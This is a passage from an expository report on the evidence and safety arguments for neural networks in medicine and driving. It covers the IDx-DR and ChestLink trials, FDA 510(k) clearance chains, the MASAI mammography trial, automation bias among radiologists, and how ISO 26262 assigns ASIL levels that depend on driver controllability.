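Between January and July 2017, ten American primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The staff who operated IDx-DR had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, which was designed with advice from the FDA. A separate company locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the software and the results until the data were final.

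The trial then compared IDx-DR's results with those of a much more thorough examination. Certified photographers widened each patient's pupils and took stereo photographs covering more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyses. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's results. A patient counted as having the disease if at least one eye had more than mild retinopathy (level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale) or a swollen macula. The photographers also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which measure the thickness of the retina and reveal swelling that photographs can miss.

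Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all procedures. The reading centre could not fully grade 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 33, which left 819 for the main analysis.

| Measure | Patients | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
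| Usable images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – | – |

The first two percentages differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. Partway through, the trial began targeting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough cases, and the model corrects specificity for this.

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For sensitivity, only the estimate exceeded the endpoint. Its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not show that true sensitivity is above 85%. It did show that sensitivity is above 75%, which was the formal condition for success. Even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 patients without a complete grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, still above 75%.

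Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less serious. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed retinopathy or swelling that threatened their sight. When OCT scans were also used to identify these patients, it detected 47 of 51. It detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow.

An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. For that dataset, experts graded the same pictures the software received, so a lesion outside the frame could not count as a miss. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute the lower sensitivity in clinics to better photography in the reference examination and less selective recruitment. Had the FDA relied on the laboratory result, it would have expected the software to miss about 3% of cases, but in clinics it missed about 13%.

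### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

The number of errors a clinic makes depends on how common the disease is among its patients. The trial recruited some participants without seeking high-risk patients, and 97 of the 500 analysed from that group, or about 19%, had the disease. The first column of results below assumes that 20% of patients have the disease, and the second assumes 10%. Both assume that all 1,000 patients have usable images.

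| | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected and referred | 174 | 87 |
| Cases missed | 26 | 13 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 726 | 816 |
| Healthy patients referred | 74 | 84 |
| Share of referrals with the disease | 70% | 51% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 3.4% | 1.5% |

"Healthy" here includes patients with mild retinopathy. The trial's confidence intervals for the first column are 18 to 36 missed cases and 58 to 94 unnecessary referrals. About 40 more patients would go to a specialist because their images were unusable.

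An unnecessary referral wastes time and may cause worry, but the specialist examines the patient before treating anything. A missed case is more serious because the patient leaves with a reassuring result.

### Why the FDA accepted the miss rate

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which contains the safety argument. IDx submitted conventional evidence for the software (written requirements, traceability, a hazard analysis and test results), covering, for example, whether the server returns the right report for the right patient. The trial provided the evidence about diagnosis, and several restrictions keep the system close to the trial's conditions.

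The network is locked, so it does not learn from new patients, and IDx agreed a protocol for deciding which later changes need a new FDA review. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics must use the Topcon NW400 camera and train their operators. These limits on patients, equipment and operators are the medical equivalent of an operational design domain.

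IDx also tested whether the result depends on who takes the pictures. Three operators using two cameras repeated the procedure ten times on each of 24 patients. For 23 patients, every usable set of images gave the same result. For the other patient, one of the ten results differed.

The remaining risk is a missed case. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening gives another chance to find it before the patient loses sight. Patients should still see an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist would find some of the missed cases.

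A flight-control computer has no similar opportunity to correct a mistake. Suppose an aircraft needs its flight-control network to respond correctly once an hour to avoid a crash. If the network failed on 13% of those occasions, the aircraft would crash after about eight hours on average, a rate more than 100 million times the FAA's ceiling for catastrophic failures. An eye clinic can tolerate a 13% miss rate because a miss affects one patient, usually leaves months to correct it, and does not make the disease worse than it would have been without the test.

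The test's value also depends on what would happen without it. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same severity scale. These studies involved other patients, so the figures are not a human benchmark under comparable conditions. But if 200 people had the disease and half of them attended an examination, ophthalmologists would detect only 73 of the 200 cases even at the 73% rate. IDx-DR would detect 174 if all 200 people took the test during a visit to their usual clinic.

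The argument from repeat screening has two weaknesses. First, the ten-fold repetition showed that IDx-DR nearly always gives the same patient the same answer, so it would probably miss the same case again if it repeated the test tomorrow. Two tests in a row would miss a given case only 1.6% of the time if their results were independent, but they are not. A test next year helps mainly because the disease may be easier to see by then. Second, the trial examined each patient at one point in time, so it did not measure how many missed cases a second screening catches.

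The FDA's argument also depends on patients returning for another screening in a year and seeing a specialist in the meantime. But IDx-DR is valuable because so many patients skip their eye examinations, and a negative result may make them less inclined to follow up.

### Performance outside the trial

The most detailed recent test of the restrictions took place at a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 inpatients examined without widening their pupils or retaking images that the system had rejected. Only 63.4% received a result. The staff could not obtain a full set of images for 10.5%, and IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 26.1%.

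Much of the gap between this figure and the American trial's 96.1% comes from the procedure. In that trial, too, only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, and retakes and eye drops raised the total to 96.1%. A clinic that skips those steps to save time loses part of the evidence for using the software, even though the software is the same.

The camera and operator also affected how often imaging succeeded. Of the 47 patients photographed with a Zeiss camera, 40% had no full set of images. A medical student's share of rejected images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. The American operators had one training session before a trial that lasted half a year, so the trial could not show how well their skill would hold up over longer gaps. Only 32% of patients with pupils smaller than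 3 millimetres received a diagnosis, and older patients were also more likely to go without one.

When the German system gave a result, it placed 41.0% of patients in a more severe category than an ophthalmologist who examined the eye through a widened pupil, and 4.8% in a less severe one. The version in this study sorted patients into four grades, so some of these disagreements were between no retinopathy and mild retinopathy, which would not lead to a referral in the American version. The patients also included children and people already treated for retinopathy, two groups the American authorisation does not cover. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overestimation as the safer error, but it still uses up specialists' appointments, which are scarce in many of the places that most need automated screening.

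Other eye-screening systems have reached the market, and the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device lists three manufacturers. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, EyeArt had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 88% in a trial of 942 patients. The same review gives AEYE-DS a sensitivity of 92–93% with handheld cameras. The fixed-camera limit therefore reflects what IDx has tested, and other makers have run trials with other equipment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% on 30,405 screening episodes in England.

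*From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which pooled sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 89%. These figures apply only to gradable images, so they would exclude more than a third of the patients in the German study. Camera type and a country's income level explained part of the variation between studies.

A weak quality check can let unreadable images through, as happened in an Indian public-health programme. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI system, a different product from IDx-DR, flagged only about 8% of those 50 eyes as unreadable. It detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral, and only 26.5% of those with macular swelling. IDx-DR's safety argument assumes that patients with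 unreadable images go to a specialist, and a system that accepts such images removes that safeguard without anyone noticing.

Products are difficult to compare because their results depend on the reference standard used to judge them. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial with two reference standards, both from the Wisconsin reading centre. Sensitivity for individual eyes was 97.3% against one and 79.6% against the other. A Dutch study of IDx-DR itself found sensitivities from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. A rival's higher published sensitivity may therefore be due to the reference standard used in its trial.

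Evidence on accuracy across patient groups is reassuring but limited. Neither the IDx-DR trial nor the trial with two standards found significant differences by sex, race or ethnicity, but the IDx-DR trial had only 198 cases divided among several groups, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Accuracy figures also leave out patients who could not be analysed. In the IDx-DR trial, Black participants made up 47% of these patients but 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two proportions suggests that chance alone would produce so large a gap only about one time in a thousand.

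### Follow-up, error reports and liability

Screening saves sight only if patients with a positive result get treatment. If half of the 174 patients referred in the first example never saw a specialist, 87 of the 200 people with the disease would benefit, about as many as with a 44% sensitive test if every referred patient saw a specialist. The pivotal trial measured detection and did not follow patients to treatment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in ACCESS, a later randomised trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This supports the claim that testing on the spot reaches more patients, but IDx-DR's original authorisation excludes most of that age group.

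The FDA page shows only one adverse-event report for this type of device, from 2025, which mentions glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The small number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose disease was missed has no reason to complain until their sight deteriorates, perhaps years later, and may never connect the loss with the test.

The glaucoma report also relates to a known limit of IDx-DR, which looks only for diabetic eye disease and must warn users of this on its label. In the pivotal trial, it did not flag 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A specialist who examined the same patients might have noticed the enlargement, so someone who treats a negative result as a full eye examination could be worse off.

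The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the diagnosis in its contracts, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because no clinician is in a position to check the device's result. The clinic still has to take adequate pictures, pass on the result and arrange the referral. Liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to find errors, but it is not evidence of how many there are.

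### ChestLink: reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, autonomously reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist as before. Unlike in annual eye screening, the patient may not be tested again a year later. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announced ChestLink's European certification in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. The Swedish medical-imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit and now owns ChestLink (Sectra, 2026).

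*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) provides the main independent evidence. It tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists classified 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal, and ChestLink correctly withheld a normal report from 1,090 of them, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It reported one of the 617 X-rays with critical findings as normal. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes that case as a very subtle pneumonia, which the hospital's report had also missed.

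ChestLink's sensitivity is high because it would have reported only 130 of the 1,529 X-rays and left the other 91.5% to radiologists. Software that picked 130 X-rays at random would have had a sensitivity of about 91.5%, but it would have reported about 94 abnormal X-rays as normal, compared with ChestLink's 10. Those 10 are still about one in 13 of its normal reports, although nine had only minor findings, such as slight wear in the spine.

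The hospitals' radiologists had recorded an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because a busy radiologist may see a worn spine and leave it out of the report. For critical findings, which are harder to justify leaving out, the figures were 93.5% for the radiologists and 99.8% for ChestLink. This is a better human benchmark than the one for IDx-DR, because the radiologists and the software read the same X-rays. But the study was retrospective, and the software's output did not affect any patient's care.

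Oxipit also claims that ChestLink made no clinically relevant errors during pilots with more than 500,000 X-rays, in which people checked its reports. It published this claim without explaining how it looked for errors or which ones it counted as relevant. Each hospital begins with an audit of past X-rays and a period of supervised use before ChestLink may report alone, so a hospital that has bought the product may still have a radiologist checking its reports.

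Certification does not make autonomous reporting legal everywhere. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that British radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report. They also point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that a patient with a normal image may still need follow-up, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

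Once radiologists stop reading these X-rays, hospitals lose their usual way of finding mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample. The sample would have to be large. If one normal report in 1,000 missed a serious finding, a hospital that checked 100 of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one of these errors.

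## Medical imaging: devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones and used alongside a doctor

Most neural networks in medical imaging mark suspicious areas or sort a worklist, and a doctor still decides. IDx-DR and ChestLink are exceptions, since each can issue a result that no doctor has checked.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The count is approximate, because the FDA finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Each entry records permission to sell a device, and a new version can have its own entry, so the list does not show how many products hospitals use.

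According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 devices listed up to the end of 2025 (96%) reached the market through 510(k), a procedure named after a section of American law. The others went through premarket approval, the most demanding route, or De Novo review, which IDx-DR went through because it was a new kind of device.

### How 510(k) clearance works

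A maker who wants 510(k) clearance has to persuade the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one:

1. The maker chooses a device that is already lawfully on sale, called the predicate.
2. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. The maker compares the technology of the two devices, and shows that any differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.
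4. If the technology differs, the maker supplies data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The earlier device used for comparison, called the predicate, does not have to contain a neural network. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 155 devices cleared by this route in 2024. Their makers relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 50 did not use AI.

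When the FDA accepts a new kind of moderate-risk device through De Novo review, it also sets special controls that every later device of that kind must meet. For software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease in images, these controls require makers to test the software alone, show that doctors perform better with it, and tell users about situations in which it may fail. Comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate, therefore determines which rules apply, but most of the evidence about accuracy comes from the tests.

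### From wrist fractures to breast cancer

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint obtained clearance for Transpara in November 2018 by comparing it with OsteoDetect, software for detecting wrist fractures.

ScreenPoint acknowledges in its summary, reproduced by Innolitics, that the two products detect different diseases in different images of different patients. It argued that they nevertheless have a similar intended use, because both help a doctor find and assess abnormalities and neither replaces the doctor's review. It also argued that the main risks, false alarms and missed findings, were similar and that the special controls already dealt with them. The FDA agreed.

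ScreenPoint ran its own study of Transpara because OsteoDetect's accuracy on wrists could not show that Transpara finds breast cancer. Fourteen American radiologists read 240 past examinations twice, once with Transpara and once without, at least a month apart. The examinations included 100 with cancer, 100 normal ones and 40 that had led to false alarms. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. The AUC rose from 0.866 without Transpara to 0.886 with it, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.010 to 0.030. Twelve of the 14 radiologists improved.

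This is reasonable evidence of a small benefit under test conditions. But 42% of the cases in the study had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who expect cancer in nearly half of cases may read images differently from those who see hundreds of normal ones in a row.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 image-reading devices back to their origins. Some of the chains cross from one organ to another:

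| Device | What it looks for | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect | Wrist fractures on X-rays | None (De Novo review) |
| Transpara | Breast cancer on mammograms | OsteoDetect |
| Critical Care | Air around a collapsed lung | BoneView, a fracture detector descended from OsteoDetect |
| EchoGo Pro | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound | Koios DS for Breast, which looks for breast lesions |

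Transpara became the predicate for eight other breast devices and one for prostate cancer. Youssef and colleagues regard such changes of disease as mismatches that cast doubt on whether the devices are "equivalent". However, the FDA's regulation for OsteoDetect's class covers "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings", so changing the organ does not violate it. An earlier study by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), also found that the task often changed between a radiology device and its predicate, and traced more than a third of AI devices to first-generation predicates without AI.

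Accuracy can also decline along a chain of devices while the task stays the same. Suppose each new device can be cleared if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could have fallen by ten points without any device failing its comparison. Transpara 1.7.0 was cleared against version 1.6.0, and the main test appears to have been that it performed no worse, according to Innolitics. New evidence that doctors benefit from each device would limit this decline.

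Outsiders can seldom check how good the evidence is. For 56 of the 98 devices that Youssef and colleagues examined, the public summary did not explain how the maker had established the right answers for the test images. Only 13 of the devices had peer-reviewed publications, and two of those were prospective studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices of all kinds and counts six randomised trials. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing between products has to rely on the public record.

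Evidence that the devices improve patients' health is rarer still. Researchers found that makers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for this, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

### Changing a network after clearance

A maker can often improve a network by retraining it on more images. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k) submission. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found that 69 image-reading devices were on the American market in June 2022 and that makers had resubmitted only eight products with improvements.

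Since December 2022, American law has let makers agree future changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. IDx had already agreed a protocol for changes to IDx-DR in 2018. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices, published in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends, such as retraining the network to handle images from another brand of scanner.
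- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks before the work begins.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes could affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A maker could use a plan to retrain a mammography network on a new scanner's images, but not to turn it from a doctor's aid into a system that reports on scans without a doctor. If a retrained version fails its tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker should tell users that a plan exists and what each update changed.

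To guard against drift, the law also requires a later product that uses such a device as its predicate to be compared with the version the FDA cleared, not with one the maker has since changed under its plan.

The plan's tests have to be sound, because the FDA will not review each new version before release. Reusing test images is one danger. Suppose a maker retrains a network ten times and tests every version on the same 300 cancers. If the true sensitivity is 90% each time, each result has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would look nearly three points better than it is. Versions of the same network tend to make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but a maker who picks the best result still needs new images to confirm it.

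Test results also depend on the choice of cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography network. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a negative result, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older. A maker who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would report a clear improvement, although the new version was no better on the cancers they had missed.

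### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how networks perform alongside doctors. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to keep up where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether Transpara could replace many of the second readings.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7.0 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10.

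For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The numbers of false alarms and interval cancers in the table below are calculated from the published figures.

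| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

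Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But the trial's main purpose was to test whether removing second readings would cause more cancers to be missed. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand that the new procedure would pass if the data ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

The MASAI trial passed narrowly. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ScreenPoint nevertheless writes in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that Transpara contributed to a 12% reduction. The trial supports the weaker claim that interval cancers did not increase by as much as a fifth.

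The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Apart from random variation, most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have appeared after the follow-up period or never caused symptoms. Early detection can save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive type that is most likely to be harmless. These findings suggest useful early detection, but the trial did not measure deaths.

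MASAI is stronger evidence than a test of the software alone because it measured the whole procedure, including any mistakes radiologists made by trusting the network. It also showed that the procedure could cope with a software failure, since the 342 examinations that Transpara failed to analyse went to standard reading.

The trial's conditions were narrow, however. All the women attended one of four sites in south-western Sweden, and all the images came from one manufacturer's equipment. Sixteen radiologists took part, 11 of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A clinic with less experienced readers, another scanner or a newer version of Transpara needs a reason to expect the same results. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading to eliminate. The 2018 clearance there covered Transpara only as a reading aid.

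*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany's national programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use a different AI system. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it. Because they chose whether to use it, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the analysis could not fully correct for.

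### Whether radiologists catch the network's errors

The safety argument for most of these devices assumes that a doctor will notice when the network is wrong. But the doctor sees the network's answer, and people tend to go along with automated suggestions (automation bias), so the doctor's errors are unlikely to be independent of the network's. If they were independent, the doctor's check would be a strong safeguard, since a network that is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor who is wrong in 18% would both be wrong in only 1.8%.

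Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured this effect with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The experimenters chose a suggested category for each mammogram and told the radiologists that it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

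| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category in 54.5% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. At that rate, the network and doctor in the example above would both be wrong in about 5.5% of all cases, three times as many as if their errors were independent. With an inexperienced radiologist, both would be wrong in about 8% of all cases.

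The experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic. A radiologist who assigns the wrong category may still recall the patient, so the error does not always mean a missed cancer. The experiment also had no group that read the images without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the radiologists would have made on their own. Its result is still hard to reconcile with a safety case that treats the doctor as an independent check.

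In ScreenPoint's own reader study, Transpara alone had an AUC of 0.887, and radiologists who used it averaged 0.886. This also suggests that the radiologists did not correct many of the software's errors while keeping its good advice, since that should have raised their AUC above the software's. They may have corrected some errors and introduced others, which an average would not show.

Makers and hospitals can reduce the problem by asking the radiologist to form a view before seeing the network's output. MASAI did this with the network's marks but showed the overall score earlier, so a low score could still encourage a radiologist to look less carefully. In MASAI, the effect was evidently too small to raise interval cancers by a fifth, but a clinic that shows the marks from the start would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

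A doctor's review protects patients differently when the network decides the order in which scans are read. Of the 98 devices studied by Youssef and colleagues, 67 were triage tools, which move urgent cases up the queue. Many look for strokes or bleeding in the brain. A doctor eventually reads every scan and can still catch a case the network misses, but that case may wait longer than it would have without the network. If four scans with false alarms move ahead of a patient with an undetected bleed, and each takes five minutes to read, the patient waits an extra 20 minutes. Even if the doctor then reads the scan correctly, it may be too late to prevent harm.

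### Recalls and monitoring after release

The maker of a faulty medical device may recall it. In the United States, a recall can be a correction such as a software update, and it does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed or that hospitals had to stop using the device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. The most common reason was diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale had missed problems that appeared in ordinary use. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

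This does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because many devices that were never recalled also lack it. Company size is another possible explanation. Companies listed on a stock exchange made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, and so hear about more faults, or have more staff to investigate them. A product that few hospitals use can have serious faults without being recalled.

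Recall records also give little information about the networks themselves, because many AI devices are scanners or monitors that contain a network, and a recall may concern a cable or a display. According to IntuitionLabs, makers had recalled 5.8% of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk study, mostly for software problems, but software includes much more than the network. Muehlematter and colleagues judged that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components of the devices they studied.

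A missed cancer is unlikely to lead to a device recall because, like missed eye disease, it may not be discovered for a year or more. Even then, the hospital would have to look up the old score to learn that the network was wrong.

Screening programmes can find such misses by comparing their records with a cancer registry, as MASAI did. This is slow, and a single clinic has too few cases to detect modest increases. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 17 interval cancers. Chance would often move that number up or down by four, so the clinic could not tell a 20% increase, to about 20, from an ordinary year. It could detect a doubling, but that could take up to two years of follow-up.

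The network's outputs can warn hospitals of a problem before they know which women have cancer. Transpara should give a score of 10 to about a tenth of screening examinations. If that share jumps to 15% after a clinic changes its X-ray equipment, staff can see within weeks that something is wrong. A stable share is weaker evidence that the network is working properly, because it could be giving the same number of high scores to the wrong women. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how makers and hospitals should measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect a gradual decline.

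## Driver assistance: networks supervised by the driver

The safety argument for a car steered by a network depends on the driver noticing the network's mistakes. On a motorway, the driver may have two seconds to do so, whereas a radiologist who doubts a network's answer can look at the image again.

Carmakers use networks in two kinds of driver assistance. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road on every journey but acts only when a crash is imminent, and its action lasts a second or two. Continuous assistance steers and controls speed for minutes or hours at a time, under the driver's supervision.

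Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and continuous driver assistance are both in service in millions of cars. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted AEB to at least 95% of their American vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The European Union has required it on every new car since July 2024. Tesla's continuous assistance system, Autopilot, was in about 2 million American cars when Tesla recalled them in December 2023. Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, was in an estimated 3.2 million by March 2026, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

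In a typical AEB system, a network picks out vehicles and pedestrians in images from a camera behind the windscreen. Conventional software then works out how soon the car would hit them, often with the help of radar, and applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted. Some simpler systems use radar alone and need no network.

Systems that assist the driver continuously must also detect the lane. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. FSD also drives through city streets, including turns and traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems on the scale defined by the engineering society SAE, so the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Tesla also runs driverless taxis, and the safety argument for those cannot rely on a driver's supervision.

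American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator has to accept a safety argument before a car goes on sale. NHTSA investigates afterwards and can demand a recall. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle first.

### How ISO 26262 counts the driver

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, sets the ASIL by grading three properties of each hazard, as Borg, Englund and colleagues explain in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019). Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to be fatal). Exposure runs from E1 to E4, where E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, according to how many drivers could prevent the harm.

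Adding the three numbers gives the level. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the most rigorous level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose that a fault makes a lane-keeping system pull the car towards the next lane on a motorway. The crash could kill (S3) and motorway driving is common (E4). The integrity level then depends entirely on the driver:

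| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Total | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Under 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

If the maker limits the force of the steering motor, a driver with both hands on the wheel can easily overpower it. The maker can then argue for C1, and the steering function, including its network, has to meet only ASIL B. Without an attentive driver, it would have to meet ASIL D.

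The reduction depends on nearly all drivers paying attention. If 5% of drivers are looking at a phone when the fault occurs and cannot react in time, at most 95% can avoid harm, and the level rises to ASIL C. If more than 10% cannot react in time, it rises to ASIL D. Under the standard, analysts may assume a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, but they must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

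A lower level means less conventional verification, but ISO 26262 still calls for code inspections and structural coverage, which suit networks poorly. Borg and colleagues held workshops with Swedish automotive experts, who confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with how networks work. They recommended surrounding the network with a "safety cage", a form of run-time monitor, and testing the whole system in simulation.

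### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or an error in the code. But a network can miss a pedestrian even when the camera, processor and software all work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

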